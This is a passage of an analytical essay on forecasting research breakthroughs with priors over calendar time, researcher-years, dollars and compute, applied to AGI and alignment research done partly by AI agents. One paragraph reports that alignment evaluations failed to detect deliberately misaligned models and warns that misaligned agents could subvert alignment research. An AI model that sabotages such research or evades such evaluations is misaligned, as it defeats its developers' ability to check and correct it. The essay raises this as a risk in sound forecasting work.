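Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per laboratory per year, and used total headcounts because they couldn't separate researchers from other staff. They had no record of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If the true ratio were constant, using the wrong value would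 not matter, for the same reason that converting years to hours doesn't. If it changed over time, Whitfill and Wu admit that the estimate based on full-size experiments could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

Both are also among Cunningham's co-authors, and the later paper calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Using AI labour instead of people would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

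*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead divides research into complementary tasks, with σ between 0 and 1. In its model, AI takes over a growing share of these tasks from people, but the tasks nobody can automate hold back research as a whole, even if AI completely replaces people in the others. The model deliberately omits experimental compute, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

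### When the researchers are AI agents

Counting researchers is harder now that AI agents also do research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

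The growth model still applies when agents do some of the research, because it relates technology to total labour, regardless of who supplies it. A prior over researcher-years therefore stays log-uniform if the total includes agents' work, converted into equivalent human researcher-years. Human researcher-years alone no longer follow a power law with technology once agents do a growing share of the work. The value of an agent's workday is hard to estimate, and it changes with each new model.

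The choice of measure matters a lot for alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Nobody knows how much effort this will take. The published agent counts cover all AI research at these companies, so they don't show how much alignment researchers rely on agents. For illustration, suppose that alignment teams use agents at the same rate as OpenAI's research organisation, that the work so far equals ten years of effort by today's human staff, and that the prior's ceiling is a thousand times that total.

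Self-reported productivity gains from AI give some idea of the exchange rate between agent and human workdays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported producing 1.4 to 2 times their normal output with AI, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. If 5.7 agent workdays double what one person achieves in a day, each agent workday is worth 0.18 of a human workday.

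| Output per person with agents | Value of an agent workday, in human workdays | Chance of success in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| 1.4 times | 0.07 | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| 2 times | 0.18 | 2.6% | 10.0% |
| 4 times | 0.53 | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| 6.7 times | 1 | 7.4% | 21.3% |

The table holds human staff and agent use constant for five years. Even so, the forecast varies by a factor of 3.6, depending on the value assigned to an agent's day. The self-reported gains are hard to interpret and come from different people than the 5.7 figure.

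The threshold model also fits alignment poorly in ways that may not apply to other research. The forecaster must be able to recognise success, but Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also warn that a misaligned agent could slow down or subvert alignment research, in which case its workdays would contribute nothing or set the research back. And if more capable systems are harder to align, the effort required isn't a fixed amount. A forecast would be more meaningful for a narrower goal with a clear test.

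Later, the exchange rate could matter more than everything else in the calculation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how many researchers OpenAI's computers could replace if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. The company can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do one researcher's daily work. That gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

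According to the Open Philanthropy report, 22,400 people published AI research in 2019. If that number has always grown by 13% a year, people have done about 430,000 researcher-years of AI research in total. One year of work by 2 million additional researchers would raise that total by 0.75 orders of magnitude, and one year by 200 million would raise it by 2.7. If the prior extends three orders of magnitude above the current total, the chance of success in that year would be 25% with 2 million additional researchers and 89% with 200 million.

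Those figures assume that the extra researchers would have enough compute for their experiments, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on this point. If each researcher needs full-size experiments, most of the 200 million would lack the compute to test their ideas.

### Averaging over the measures

A forecaster who can't decide which measure success depends on can give each some weight. In the invented field, with a thousandfold ceiling in every measure, equal weights on calendar years, researcher-years, dollars and compute give a 20.5% chance of success in ten years.

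But fifty years of failure are also evidence about the measures. Suppose the forecaster chose equal weights fifty years ago and set the floor of each prior at the total effort spent by then, or at one year for calendar time. Under each prior, the probability that the problem would still be unsolved today was the remaining headroom divided by the prior's full width. For compute, 8.8 orders of magnitude have passed and 3 remain, so the probability was 3/11.8, or 25%. To update by Bayes's rule, the forecaster multiplies each weight by this probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

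| Measure | Orders of magnitude since the floor | Probability of surviving fifty years | Weight today | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.70 | 64% | 29% | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | 1.06 | 74% | 33% | 7.1% |
| Dollars | 2.07 | 59% | 27% | 13.8% |
| Compute | 8.80 | 25% | 11% | 58.7% |
| **All four** | – | **56%** | **100%** | **13.5%** |

The updated forecast is 13.5%, a third lower than with fixed weights. Among the three growing totals, failure counts most against the fastest-growing one, because it grew the most without a solution. That total also gives the most optimistic forecast. If the problem stays open for another ten years, compute's weight will fall to 5%, and after 17 years it will be zero, because compute will have reached its ceiling. A forecaster with fixed weights would still give it 25%.

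The floor cancels out of the forecast for a single measure, but it affects the combined forecast. If compute could not have solved the problem until twenty years ago, the floor for compute should be the total at that date. The problem would then have had a 46% chance of remaining unsolved under the compute prior, and the combined forecast would be 17.3%.

Someone could reasonably stay at 20.5% only if equal weights describe what they believe today, after thinking about the record of failure. Someone who assigns equal weights because they can't choose between the measures has probably not taken the failures into account, and should update. The same distinction applied to the probability that a problem has no solution.

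Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, but changed his mind after working through an example. In it, a button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one. Alex gives each possibility 50% and refuses to change these weights. He therefore gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 42% chance (0.75³) of silence on the first three presses and a 58% chance of at least one sound. But this contradicts his 50% probability that the button never makes a sound, and someone could offer him a set of bets that he would accept and be certain to lose. Updating after each silent press would have removed the contradiction.

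In his central forecast, Davidson gave initial weights of 30% each to calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% to AGI being impossible. After updating on the failure to build AGI by 2020, he got a 7.5% probability of AGI by 2036, which he rounds to 8%. An equally weighted average of his central estimates for the three measures also came to about 8%.

He chose the weights by intuition, but gives some reasons. A measure deserves less weight if using it requires speculation, which counts against compute, and more weight if it draws on more information about the research, which counts against calendar years. He found these two considerations about equally persuasive. Someone whose calendar forecast already allowed for fast growth should also give calendar years more weight. His conservative estimate of 1% puts half the weight on calendar years and none on compute, while his aggressive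 estimate of 18% puts 10% on calendar years and 40% on compute. The two estimates also differ in other inputs, so the weights explain only part of the gap.

The Open Philanthropy report also tests how much updating matters when half the initial weight is on calendar years and half on one other measure:

| Other measure | Fixed weights | Updated weights | Other measure's weight in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
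| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 6.1% | 5.9% | 44% |
| Compute, worth as much per doubling as research | 13% | 8.3% | 23% |
| Compute, evolution model with a late start | 13% | 14% | 55% |

The update is large only where the compute version gave a high probability of success by 2020. With a late start, hardly any failures count against the compute version, and its weight rises.

Updating corrects the weights but doesn't fix carelessly chosen ceilings. Suppose the forecaster for the invented field first converts the ceilings so that every measure has the 142-year deadline. Equal weights then give 8.7% if they stay fixed and 7.7% if they are updated, so updating makes little difference. The failures now lower the weight on calendar years the most, because that prior put much of its probability on the field's early decades.

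After this conversion, researcher-years, dollars and compute all represent the same belief about dates, so weighting the four measures equally counts that belief three times. It is better to treat those three as one group and split the weight between that group and calendar years. With an even split, the forecast is 10.3% before updating and 8.7% after.

### Setting a ceiling and checking its dates

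A forecaster can start with the measure that seems closest to the cause of success and set the ceiling in that measure alone. They can then write down a growth path and find the dates when the total will reach the ceiling and the halfway point on the log scale. Those dates are often easier to judge than a number of orders of magnitude.

In the alignment illustration, agents double what each person achieves and the ceiling is a thousandfold. If combined effort triples each year, as research effort at the leading laboratories recently has, the prior gives an even chance of success within 4.7 years and certainty within 8. If effort grows by 10% a year, these periods lengthen to 29 and 65 years. Someone who finds certainty within eight years absurd has to raise the ceiling, doubt the growth rate, or assign some probability to the problem having no solution.

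Converting the ceiling into other measures helps with that decision. Eight years of threefold growth would multiply yearly effort by about 6,600. If the number of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year over the same period, it would increase more than 10,000-fold. A forecaster who doubts that anyone could build or power so many chips should lower the growth rate and recalculate the dates before choosing a measure.

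Finally, the forecaster can test how much the choice of measure still matters by comparing the forecast with one from a calendar-year prior that has the same deadline. Suppose the alignment field is twenty years old and effort grows by 10% a year. The chance of success in the next ten years is then 21% with the prior on effort and 28% with the prior on calendar years. If that difference would change a decision, the forecaster can weight the two priors and update the weights on the twenty years of failure.
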